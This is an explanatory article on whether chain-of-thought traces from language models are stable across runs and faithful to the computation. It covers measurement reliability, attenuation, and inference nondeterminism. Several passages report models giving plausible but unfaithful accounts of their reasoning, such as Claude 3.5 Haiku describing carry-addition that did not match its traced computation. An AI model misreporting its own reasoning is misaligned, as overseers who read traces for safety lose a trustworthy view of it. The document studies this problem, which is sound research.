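# Consistency of chain-of-thought explanations and the limits of what they show about a model's internals

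## What is repeated, and what reliability and faithfulness mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. Users read it to check the answer, and safety researchers read it for early signs of harmful behaviour. Most of these readers take it, at least loosely, as an account of how the model got to its answer.

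A model's explanation of its answer can change from one attempt to the next. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime. The model tries small divisors in turn, finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and answers no. The person asks again in the same words in a new conversation. This time the model writes that 91 is 100 minus 9, a difference of two squares, so it equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and again it answers no. Both arguments are sound, but the two transcripts alone don't show whether the model ran a different procedure each time. It may have run the same procedure twice, in which case at least one of the texts doesn't describe it. The model may have needed neither argument, since 91 is a stock example of a number that looks prime and isn't, and the model could have learned the answer in training.

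### Why two runs differ

A model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token that could come next after the prompt, picks one, adds it to the end of the prompt, and repeats the process. Each pick therefore depends on the prompt and all the tokens picked so far, as *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (2023) describes. The model produces its final answer the same way, with the whole trace as part of the input.

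A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding, and two runs (complete generations from one prompt) should in principle come out the same. Above zero, the model sometimes picks less likely tokens, and does so more often as the temperature rises. If "Let's try" and "Notice that" are both fairly probable openings to the answer about 91, either may come up, and the rest of the trace has to continue from it, so one early pick can lead to a different argument. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) writes a model's response as a function of the prompt and a random seed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model as defining a distribution over many possible chains, so any one transcript is a single draw from that distribution.

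Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use this variation by sampling many chains of thought and keeping the most common final answer, a procedure also known as majority voting. The rationale is that a hard problem has several good routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In their opening example, a sum about a woman who sells eggs, two of the sampled outputs reach $18 by different steps and another contains a mistake. Varied reasoning is harmless and even helpful to someone who only wants the answer, but puzzling to someone who wants to learn about the model from the reasoning.

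### A report, and a part of the computation

A chain of thought is part of the model's computation, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. The name can also lead people to read the text as a report of steps that took place inside the model. The text can fill one of these roles without the other more easily than readers might expect.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain the second role with a whiteboard. Imagine a person in a room with a problem on the board. Every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they walked in, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever they need for the next interval: a partial result, perhaps, or an abbreviation that makes sense only to them. Much of the work would never reach the board. A model is in roughly this position, because the tokens are the only thing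 that carries information from one step to the next. (Implementations do store some intermediate values to save time, but the model could recompute all of these from the tokens.)

Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program reads the list so far, works out the next number and appends it. It needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but few people would call those numbers an explanation of how it did so, since the rule appears nowhere in the list. Another program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back, so that its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. This program would work just as well, but anyone who read the list literally would be wrong about what the numbers meant.

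So a text can affect the answer and still be a poor report. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call a chain causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, and they note that a causal chain may still leave out steps that mattered. Levy and colleagues go further and state that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. The Catalan example doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that a working state need not also be a report, but in some cases it could be both. When a model writes "7 × 13" and then "no", the factorisation may be exactly what it used, even though the trace doesn't explain how it found the 7.

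### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Correctness is separate from both and means that the answer, or a step toward it, is true.

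Barez and colleagues recount an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it combined several routes, including something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't match the computation the researchers traced.

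*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can also get a question wrong and accurately describe the bad reasoning behind its answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to be procedurally correct as well as accurate about the model, which would rule out such a description. Requiring only accuracy about the model seems more useful, because someone looking for the cause of an error most needs an accurate account of the faulty reasoning. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness cover wrong predictions as well as right ones.

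They also warn against judging faithfulness by reading the explanation. A person who could tell from the text alone whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations are useful doesn't help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Lastly, they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

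### Reliability and validity

These two terms come from the theory of measurement. Reliability is the share of the differences between measured items that would reappear if somebody repeated the measurement. Suppose five people weigh themselves on a bathroom scale, then do it again a minute later. If the scale is reliable, the differences between their weights will be about the same both times. When the repeat takes place under the same conditions, as it does here, this is usually called test-retest reliability.

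Because the definition depends on differences between items, reliability depends on which items are measured. A scale whose readings wobble by a kilogram is reliable for a family with a toddler and a large father, but unreliable for five rowers who all weigh within a kilogram of one another. Likewise, a score computed from chains of thought may separate a varied set of models or questions well but fail to separate a set that are nearly equal.

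A measurement is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Suppose one of the rowers treats his weight as a measure of fitness. Even if the scale is accurate to the gram, his weight could be a poor measure of his fitness. Weighing himself again won't expose the mistake, because he gets the same number every morning and may even grow more confident in it.

With chains of thought, either the trace itself or a score assigned to it can stand in for the number on the scale. If a reader treats the trace as a reading of the model's computation, its validity is its faithfulness. If a researcher scores the trace, for instance on whether it mentions a hint planted in the prompt, that score has its own reliability and validity. The comparison with the scale is imperfect because a model's computation can differ between runs, since different tokens go into it. A person's weight hardly changes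 in a minute, so two different readings in that time mean the scale is wrong, but two conflicting traces might each be right about their own run.

### Four kinds of repetition

Repeating a study of reasoning text can mean any of the following.

| What researchers repeat | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | The model and the exact wording | The tokens that chance picks |
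| The question, reworded or translated | The model and the meaning of the question | The wording, and the tokens that chance picks |
| The grading of a trace | The trace, to the letter | The grader, or the same grader's judgement |
| An analysis of the model's internals | The model | The data for the analysis, or its random seed |

Rerunning the same prompt is the cleanest of these, but it is less common than it appears. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) samples five responses to each question at a temperature of 0.7, but uses a different prompt template for each, designed to bring out a different reasoning strategy. Differences among the five responses therefore reflect both chance and the change in instructions.

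When a question is reworded, some of the difference between a model's responses may likewise be variation that would appear if the model were asked the same wording twice. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, put questions to models in seven languages and, as a control, in an English paraphrase. They acknowledge that they did not resample an identical prompt at non-zero temperature, which would have isolated the variation due to chance. It is also unclear how much a question can be reworded and still be the same question. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output, though few people would say that this makes it a new question.

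Studies often involve too many traces for people to read, so researchers have another language model, the judge, grade them by answering a question such as whether the reasoning contains a false premise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a direct check on this step, in which the same judge classified 200 input-output pairs a second time. The text was the same both times, so any disagreement comes from the judging. Agreement would not show that the judge is right, and a different judge might be wrong in other ways.

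Researchers can also study activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a prompt, instead of the text. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer that the model is about to give. The result depends on the training examples and the random seed, so a second probe may pick out something different in the same model. People use internal analysis partly to find out whether a trace is faithful, so it matters whether repeating the analysis gives the same result.

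"Consistency" is often used for several of these kinds of agreement, and for other things too. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) counts a transcript as consistent if the answer follows from the reasoning in it, which can be checked from a single run. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses questions about H5N1 bird flu and takes the terms "repeatability" and "reproducibility" from laboratory science. Wang and colleagues use "self-consistency" for agreement among final answers, whether or not the reasons match.

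### Stable or unstable, faithful or unfaithful

A trace is stable if repetition produces much the same reasoning. Anyone can check stability by comparing two transcripts, but checking faithfulness takes evidence about the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg record a working assumption in their field that would partly link the two: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. They leave open whether the assumption is sound. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it fails for language models, where inputs that look nearly identical to a person can lead to different predictions. Even if it held, it would mostly help identify unfaithful explanations, since a few matching explanations are weak evidence of faithfulness.

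A trace can be stable or unstable, and faithful or unfaithful, in any combination. An example of a stable and faithful trace is a model adding a long column of figures by writing a running total after each one. The totals are the same in every run, and the model uses each total to get the next. Even this trace is only partly faithful, because it leaves out how the model did each addition.

Stable text can also fail to explain the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes a model that gave opposite answers to one question under two experimental conditions. Both chains of thought contain the same three facts, about a Japanese astronomer, a comet of 1965 and a guitar teacher, so those facts alone can't explain why the answers differed.

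The two answers about 91 could be both unstable and faithful. If the model actually found the factor 7 by trial in one run and used the difference of squares in the other, then each trace accurately describes its own run. Sun and colleagues also allow that two correct traces can legitimately differ.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of a trace that is neither stable nor faithful. A model is asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B is "plausible", the model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common and a player like Silva could well take one. When the options are swapped, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and midfielders don't. Only the letter stayed the same, which could be coincidence in a single pair, but neither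 explanation mentions it.

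## How measurement noise limits what an explanation can be shown to reveal

If a model's explanations reflect its computation, then questions that get different explanations should also involve different computations. A researcher can test this by giving each question two scores, one for the explanation and one for the computation, and checking how strongly the scores correlate. Random variation in either score from one run to the next weakens the correlation. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the explanations don't reflect the computation, or only that the scores are noisy.

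Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's explanations give a hint more credit on the questions where it matters more. The researcher plants a hint about the answer in each of 200 questions, and a grader scores each chain of thought from 0 to 10 for how much it credits the hint. The researcher also measures the model's reliance on the hint more directly, by blocking the parts of the network that process it and recording how far the probability of the chosen answer falls. This study and its figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any study with this design.

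### A score as a target value plus noise

The usual model of such scores, as Li and Ni (2026) set it out in *Measured or Real?*, is

$$x_{i,s} = \theta_i + e_{i,s}$$

Here $x_{i,s}$ is the explanation score for question $i$ in run $s$. The target value $\theta_i$ is question $i$'s average score over all possible runs, and the noise $e_{i,s}$ is the difference between the score in run $s$ and that average. Runs are the replicates in this example because they are the source of randomness the researcher wants to average over. If each run also gets a fresh grading, the noise includes the grader's inconsistency.

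More runs average out only the noise. A grader who always gives long traces two extra points shifts the target values themselves.

Call the variance of the target values across questions $\tau^2$ and the variance of the noise $\sigma^2$. The reliability of a score from one run is the share of the total variance that comes from the targets:

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the targets have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 6, the reliability is 0.4. Nobody observes the targets, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated scores, usually with an intraclass correlation (ICC). Take four questions with two runs each:

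| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The variance within each pair of runs is 2, 2, 2 and 0, which gives an average of 1.5 as the estimate of the noise. The four means have a variance of 1.67. Some of that is noise too, because averaging two runs only halves it, so 0.75 has to come off. This leaves 0.92 for the targets, and the ICC is 0.92 / (0.92 + 1.5), or about 0.38. In the standard notation, with $K$ runs per question,

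$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (K-1)\,MSW}$$

where $MSW$ is the average variance within questions (1.5 here) and $MSB$ is $K$ times the variance of the means (3.33 here). Four questions are far too few for a good estimate. If the runs happen to disagree more than the questions do, the ICC even comes out negative, although a true reliability can't be.

Averaging more runs helps in a predictable way. The mean of $K$ runs has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/K$, and substituting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

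$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With a single-run reliability of 0.4, the mean of five runs has a reliability of 2 / 2.6, or 0.77.

Li and Ni give a real example by measuring how hard each of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions is for each of 15 small language models. Their replicates are prompts that differ in wording, option order, and whether they include solved examples. With one prompt, the reliability of a question's measured difficulty is at most 0.65 for every model. Averaged over 32 prompts, it is at least 0.85 for every model that does clearly better than chance. For the two models that barely do better than chance, it rises only from 0.04 to about 0.55, because the real differences in difficulty between questions are so small.

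Reliability can be low even when the noise is small, as with the five rowers on the bathroom scale. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while the surrounding arrows pointed the same way (easy trials) or the opposite way (hard trials). In the first of their studies, reaction times on the easy trials had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74. The slowdown on the hard trials had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of only 0.40. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so the differences between people are small compared with the error.

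An effect can thus be easy to demonstrate and still have low test-retest reliability. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name blue ink when it spells the word "red". Planted hints could easily have a similar effect. If they sway the model by about the same amount on almost every question, the average effect will replicate well, but the researcher will struggle to tell which questions show a larger effect.

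### How noise shrinks a correlation

Let $X$ be the explanation score and $Y$ the internal measure, with target values $T_X$ and $T_Y$. If the noise in each score is unrelated to the other score and to the targets, it adds nothing to their covariance, so $\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \text{Cov}(T_X,T_Y)$. Noise does add to the variances. By the definition of reliability, $\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}(T_X)/\rho_X$, and likewise for $Y$. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

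$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T_X,T_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(T_X)/\rho_X}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(T_Y)/\rho_Y}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Suppose the explanation score has a reliability of 0.4 and the internal measure a reliability of 0.8. Even if their targets matched perfectly, the expected correlation would be √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.57. Someone who squared this figure in the usual way would report that the explanations account for 32% of the variation in the model's reliance on the hint, and might wrongly conclude that they leave out the rest, when the gap is due entirely to measurement noise.

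The table shows how far more runs would raise the ceiling if the researcher averaged only the explanation score.

| Runs averaged | Reliability of the explanation score | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Most of the benefit of rerunning a prompt comes from the first few runs. After about six, noise in the explanations is no larger a problem than noise in the internal measure, which more runs can't reduce.

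The ceiling applies to the correlation that a very large set of questions would show. In a sample of 200 questions, the correlation could reach 0.62 by chance alone. Hedge and colleagues point out that noise shrinks correlations on average but occasionally produces a spuriously high one, so published correlations can end up too large if journals favour significant results.

Most true correlations are well short of perfect, and measurement noise increases the sample needed to detect them. Hedge and colleagues calculate how many participants a study needs for an 80% chance of finding a correlation. A true correlation of 0.7 requires 13 people with perfect measures and 22 if both measures have a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.5 requires 29 people with perfect measures. If the measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, the observed correlation falls to 0.26 and the study needs 113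 people. A study of explanations with 30 questions and one run per question could easily miss a correlation of that size.

Noise also weakens comparisons between groups. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* disputes several earlier studies that treated reliability as a concern only for differences between individuals. If a researcher compares the explanation scores of two models, noise doesn't change the expected gap in points, but it widens the spread of scores around each average. With a reliability of 0.4, the gap divided by that spread is about 63% of what it would be without noise.

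### Correcting for the noise

Noise multiplies the true correlation by a factor that can be calculated from the reliabilities of the two measures. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed dividing the observed correlation by this factor to recover the true one. Hedge and colleagues applied his formula to two tasks in which people have to hold back a key press, where the signal to stop is a tone in one task and a particular letter in the other. The correlation between the tasks rose from 0.52 to 0.90. Hedge and colleagues present such figures as illustrations and advise against drawing inferences from them, because the reliabilities used in the formula are themselves estimates.

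*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between psychological scales in people and in language models. It applies the correction only to the human correlations, sets results above 1 to 1 and those below −1 to −1, and acknowledges that its conclusion depends on trustworthy reliability estimates. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) estimates reliability by splitting the measurements into halves and correlating them, and it flags or discards splits where that correlation is zero or negative.

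Li and Ni show that the correction can produce impossible values. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and gave each training picture two difficulty scores. One measures how large the classifier's error is early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. Both scores depend on the random seed. For each class, they averaged the scores over two seeds, correlated the two scores across about 500 pictures, and divided the correlation by the square root of the product of the scores' estimated reliabilities. In 70 of the 100 classes, the result had an absolute value greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The largest was about 24,000, probably because they set a tiny minimum for the denominator so that the formula would always return a number.

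Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and dividing by a number near zero gives a very large result. The single-seed reliabilities over all 50,000 pictures were higher, at 0.58 and 0.84, so the low values may be partly due to a narrower spread of difficulty within each class. Correlated errors also affect the count of 70. Both scores came from the same two training runs, and their errors within a run had a correlation of 0.28, which inflates the correlation between the scores even before the division. Li and Ni therefore offer these values only as an illustration of the failure.

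Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is still infinite when the correlation is computed from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from another, even among cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. This is because the squared correction grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the estimated reliability. Suppose the estimate is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a small range above zero. Estimates between 0.025 and 0.05 are then half as likely as those between 0.05 and 0.1, but they make the squared correction at least twice as large, so they contribute at least as much to the average. The same is true of estimates between 0.0125 and 0.025, and of every smaller range formed by halving again, so the contributions add up to infinity.

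The proof assumes that the correlation carries no information about the reliability estimates once the targets are fixed, and that the chance of an estimate falling in any small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width. The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. If the true reliability is above zero, estimates close to zero become exponentially rare as the number of items grows, so in practice the danger fades quickly. Infinite error is therefore a real concern for a study with 50 questions and poor scores, but less so for one with thousands of questions and decent scores.

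Cutting impossible values back to 1 makes the error finite, but it is still large. Li and Ni simulated studies with 50 items and three replicates per item, where the mean of the replicates had a reliability of 0.2 and the true correlation was 0.4. The mean squared error was 0.52 with the cut-back correction and 0.12 with no correction.

Their own method, gated disattenuation, first runs a significance test on each reliability to check whether the items differ by more than noise alone would produce. If either reliability fails, the method returns the original correlation. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities rather than the estimates, which makes the correction smaller and safer. In the simulated studies just described, it returned the original correlation 87% of the time and did no better than making no correction at all. With 500 items, it did so only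 12% of the time and cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048.

So the method mostly prevents harm in small studies and helps in large ones. It isn't always the best choice, because when the true correlation was 0.8 and there were only 50 items, Li and Ni's method had an error of 0.42, against 0.29 for another method they tested. They also calculated a range of plausible values for the true correlation. At a reliability of 0.2, the range was about 1.9 wide on average, on a scale that is only 2 wide. A researcher with explanation scores this noisy would do better to collect more runs than to look for a better formula.

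The method did have usable data when the two difficulty scores covered all 50,000 pictures and came from different training runs. It raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Other estimates from the same data ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't show which estimate is closest because nobody knows the true value.

### Which differences count as noise

All of this depends on what the researcher chooses to average over. Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding this before the analysis. A feature of the set-up is a replicate if the reported result doesn't name its setting and any setting could replace any other. If the result names the setting, the feature is a protocol, and each setting needs its own result. When in doubt, they treat the feature as a protocol, because averaging can hide a disagreement between settings, while reporting them separately only loses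 some statistical power if they agree.

Li and Ni's example uses ARC-Easy, the set of science questions mentioned above. They asked each question with no solved examples in the prompt and with two. Researchers usually state this choice when they report accuracy, so it counts as a protocol. Within each protocol, they averaged over 16 prompts, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples but lost by 16.6 with two. Averaging the two protocols puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Across four sets of questions, Li and Ni found 16 reversals among 270 pairs of models, and averaging still produced a single winner in 15 of them.

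But 15 of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they largely reflect how poorly that model handles one prompt format. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of writing them into the question, the model's two-shot accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 and the drop disappeared. They didn't test Qwen2-1.5B this way, so it's unclear whether the ranking would still reverse.

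The drop also exposes a weakness in the rule. The two examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by between 10 and 12 points under three of the four wordings, and by 51 under the fourth. The rule treats wording as a replicate because hardly anyone names the wording when they report a score. But the fourth wording is a poor stand-in for the others, and averaging over the wordings hides that difference, just as averaging over the protocols hid one. It seems wise to look at the individual settings before trusting the average, even when the rule treats them as replicates.

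These models chose an option letter without writing any reasoning, but the same rule applies to chains of thought. If a researcher claims that a model's explanations reveal its use of hints at a temperature of 0.7, the temperature is a protocol and the runs are replicates. If the claim is about explanations in Chinese, the language is a protocol. A grader is a protocol if the claim is about how that particular grader scores the traces, and a replicate if the claim is about what any competent grader would find.

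Internal measures are also hard to compare across networks, because two trained networks can store the same information in different coordinates. Li and Ni note that a seed counts as a replicate only if each coordinate means the same thing under every seed.

### What the ceiling takes for granted

A chain of thought can vary between runs of the same question because the model did something different each time. The formula for attenuation treats this variation as noise, because it assumes that each question has one target value. Suppose the model uses the hint at random in half of its runs on every question, and its explanation always reports accurately whether it did. The explanation scores 10 when the model uses the hint and 0 when it doesn't, so every question has a target value of 5. Because the questions don't differ, the reliability is zero, and a study that compares averages across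 questions will find no relation between the explanation and the internal measure, even though every explanation is faithful. A researcher who took both measures from the same run would find them perfectly correlated.

This case also breaks the assumption of independent errors, because what the formula counts as noise in the two scores is a shared change in what the model did. For training seeds, Li and Ni recommend taking the two scores from different runs when the scores' errors are strongly correlated, which makes sense for their purpose. Doing the same with explanations would discard the shared change that a faithful explanation is supposed to track.

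Scores paired from the same run may share errors unrelated to faithfulness. A long trace might get a higher grade for crediting the hint and also, for some technical reason, show a larger effect when the researcher blocks the hint. The two scores would then correlate even if the explanations were uninformative. Dividing by a reliability can't remove this shared error, since it only rescales the whole correlation. The researcher could instead treat each run as the item being measured, grading the same trace several times and repeating the internal analysis on the same run. Only the grading and the analysis would then count as noise. The researcher would also check separately whether trace length explains the result.

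The ceiling also applies only to the questions in the study. If their targets had a variance of 1 instead of 4 and the noise stayed the same, the reliability of the explanation score would fall from 0.4 to 0.14, even though the model, the grader and the explanations would be no worse.

Noise cannot explain every weak result. It shrinks a correlation by a factor, so a large enough study can put an upper limit on the true correlation. Suppose a study of 2,000 questions finds a correlation of 0.05, and the researcher has precisely estimated the reliabilities of the two measures as 0.4 and 0.8. Allowing for sampling error, the correlation is below about 0.1, and dividing by 0.57 (the square root of 0.4 × 0.8) to correct for noise gives a limit below 0.2. Unless the target values are the wrong thing to compare, as with the model that uses hints at random, the explanation scores in this study give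 little information about how much the model relies on the hint from one question to the next.

Even then, the finding would be about scores across a set of questions. Hedge and colleagues stress that low reliability doesn't make their tasks invalid, only poor at telling individuals apart. Similarly, a ceiling of 0.57 limits what a study can detect but doesn't show that any particular explanation is false. To find out whether one trace describes its own run, a researcher needs evidence from that run, such as whether the answer changes when the hint is blocked partway through.

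## Running the same prompt again

A researcher can find out how noisy a model's explanations are by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the outputs. The researcher might compare the final answers, their scores, the cost of producing them or the reasoning text, but a finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Completions often vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that ought to remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post summarising the company's work.

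The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the post's extreme example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A language model adds up an enormous number of products to get the probability of each token. Adding them in a different order changes the rounding, which usually shifts the probabilities too little to change which token is most likely. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tiny shift can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. In its example, a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A different order of addition could make "butter" more likely, and everything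 after it may change. A long chain of thought has many tokens, so it has many chances for a near tie.

Thinking Machines attributes changes in the order of addition between identical requests to the load on the server. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the software may divide up its sums differently for a larger batch. The same prompt can therefore produce two different outputs because a different number of other people were using the service, even when every calculation is deterministic. Willison (2025) quotes the company's objection to the common assumption that the order changes because the processor's cores finish their work unpredictably. The company says that running a language model usually involves no step where cores add to a shared total as they finish.

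Engineers can rewrite the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to the forum post, all 1,000 completions were identical after this change. Joshi and colleagues note that the change also slows the system, and that a provider may still update the model without changing its name.

They also argue against making identical output the goal, because a single fixed output hides everything else the model might have written. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to show that 91 isn't prime by trial division or by a difference of squares. A perfectly deterministic system would produce the same argument every time, so the explanation would look completely stable, but repeating the prompt would add no information.

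### Scores and answers

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores and costs vary over 30 runs of the same set-up, but didn't compare the reasoning text. It tested ten strategies for getting answers out of GPT-4.1 Nano, ranging from asking for the answer directly, to asking for a chain of thought, to searching through many partial solutions. It also tested 12 models with direct questions. The six tasks include number puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnets.

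One of these tasks, HotpotQA, asks questions that require facts from several documents. The best strategy on this task beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head comparisons between runs. The two strategies were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as looking up a document, and Fleet of Agents, which pursues several lines of reasoning and concentrates on the promising ones. The 77% figure applies only to HotpotQA, though the paper's abstract gives it without naming the task. The equivalent figure for the two leading models on HotpotQA was 88%.

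Two equal strategies would each win about half the time, and a strategy with a win rate of 77% still loses about 23% of comparisons. If the scores of both strategies follow bell curves of the same width, their averages are about one standard deviation apart, and someone who ran each strategy five times and compared the averages would pick the better one about 95% of the time.

Results on individual questions vary more than these totals suggest. Potatmitis and colleagues divided the variance of question-level scores among several sources. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. About a quarter (24.8% and 26.7%) remained after they allowed for the task, the question, the system, each system's performance on each question, the run and the number of tokens. They call this part unexplained. But allowing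 for each system's average on each question leaves only differences between runs, so most of the remainder should come from the same system getting the same question right in one run and wrong in another. Many of these flips cancel out in an average over 100 questions.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably narrow the spread of scores in the nine combinations of strategy and task that Potatmitis and colleagues checked. They suggest batching and random choices built into some of the strategies as possible reasons. Clearer prompts raised the scores but left the spread about the same, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce it either. The spread did shrink on one number puzzle when they rated partial solutions with an exact check instead of the fallible evaluator that the search strategies normally use.

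Average results can repeat closely even when individual answers don't. Cochran (2026) gives an example in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, which tests Zhao's earlier claim that signs of uncertainty during a chain of thought can predict whether the answer is right. Cochran registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

The method has a model write one chain of thought and splits it into steps. After each step, the model finishes the problem five times from that point, and the program records the five answers. It then calculates their entropy, a measure of how much they disagree:

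$$H_k = -\sum_a p_k(a)\,\ln p_k(a)$$

Here $p_k(a)$ is the share of the answers after step $k$ that equal $a$. The entropy is 0 if all five answers agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five are different. A trajectory is the list of these entropies, without any reasoning text. A chain whose answers converge might have the trajectory 1.61, 0.50, 0.

Zhao claimed that chains whose entropy never rises are more likely to end in a correct answer. Cochran confirmed this for three ordinary models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, such chains were 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the others on primary-school maths problems and 27.5 points more accurate on a harder set of 500 problems.

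Cochran also ran this model on the harder problems a second time. The overall results barely changed. The model got 50.5% of the problems right both times, the entropy never rose in 14.6% of chains the first time and 14.4% the second, and the difference in accuracy went from 27.5 to 25.4 points. The two generations agreed much less on individual problems:

| What Cochran compared | Problems where it matched |
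|---|---|
| The final answer | 47.6% |
| Whether the answer was right | 76.1% |
| Whether the entropy never rose | 83.3% |
| The whole trajectory | 3.0% |

Most chains have at least one rise in entropy, so two unrelated sets of results would match on about 75% of the problems by chance. The observed 83.3% is only about a third of the way from there to perfect agreement. Agreement on whether the answer was right is about halfway from the 50% expected by chance to 100%.

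Cochran doesn't explain why so few whole trajectories match, but a low figure is likely because a match requires the same number of points and the same entropy at each point. A typical trajectory for this model on these problems has seven points. If each had a 60% chance of matching, independently of the others, all seven would match less than 3% of the time. Each entropy also comes from only five sampled answers, so the trajectories could differ even if the model wrote exactly the same chain twice.

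Cochran points out that the two generations also had different token limits. The limit was 600 tokens per chain in one, which cut off 36% of the chains, and 1,280 in the other, which cut off 3.2%. The 3.0% therefore reflects this change as well as chance.

Cochran's program came closer to an exact repeat by accident. While running another model, Mistral, it crashed and then processed one problem a second time with the same random seed. Mistral gave a different answer. Cochran concludes that fixing the seed doesn't make the software's output repeatable. But restarting a program can also change which random numbers it uses for which problem, so this one case can't show whether rounding caused the difference.

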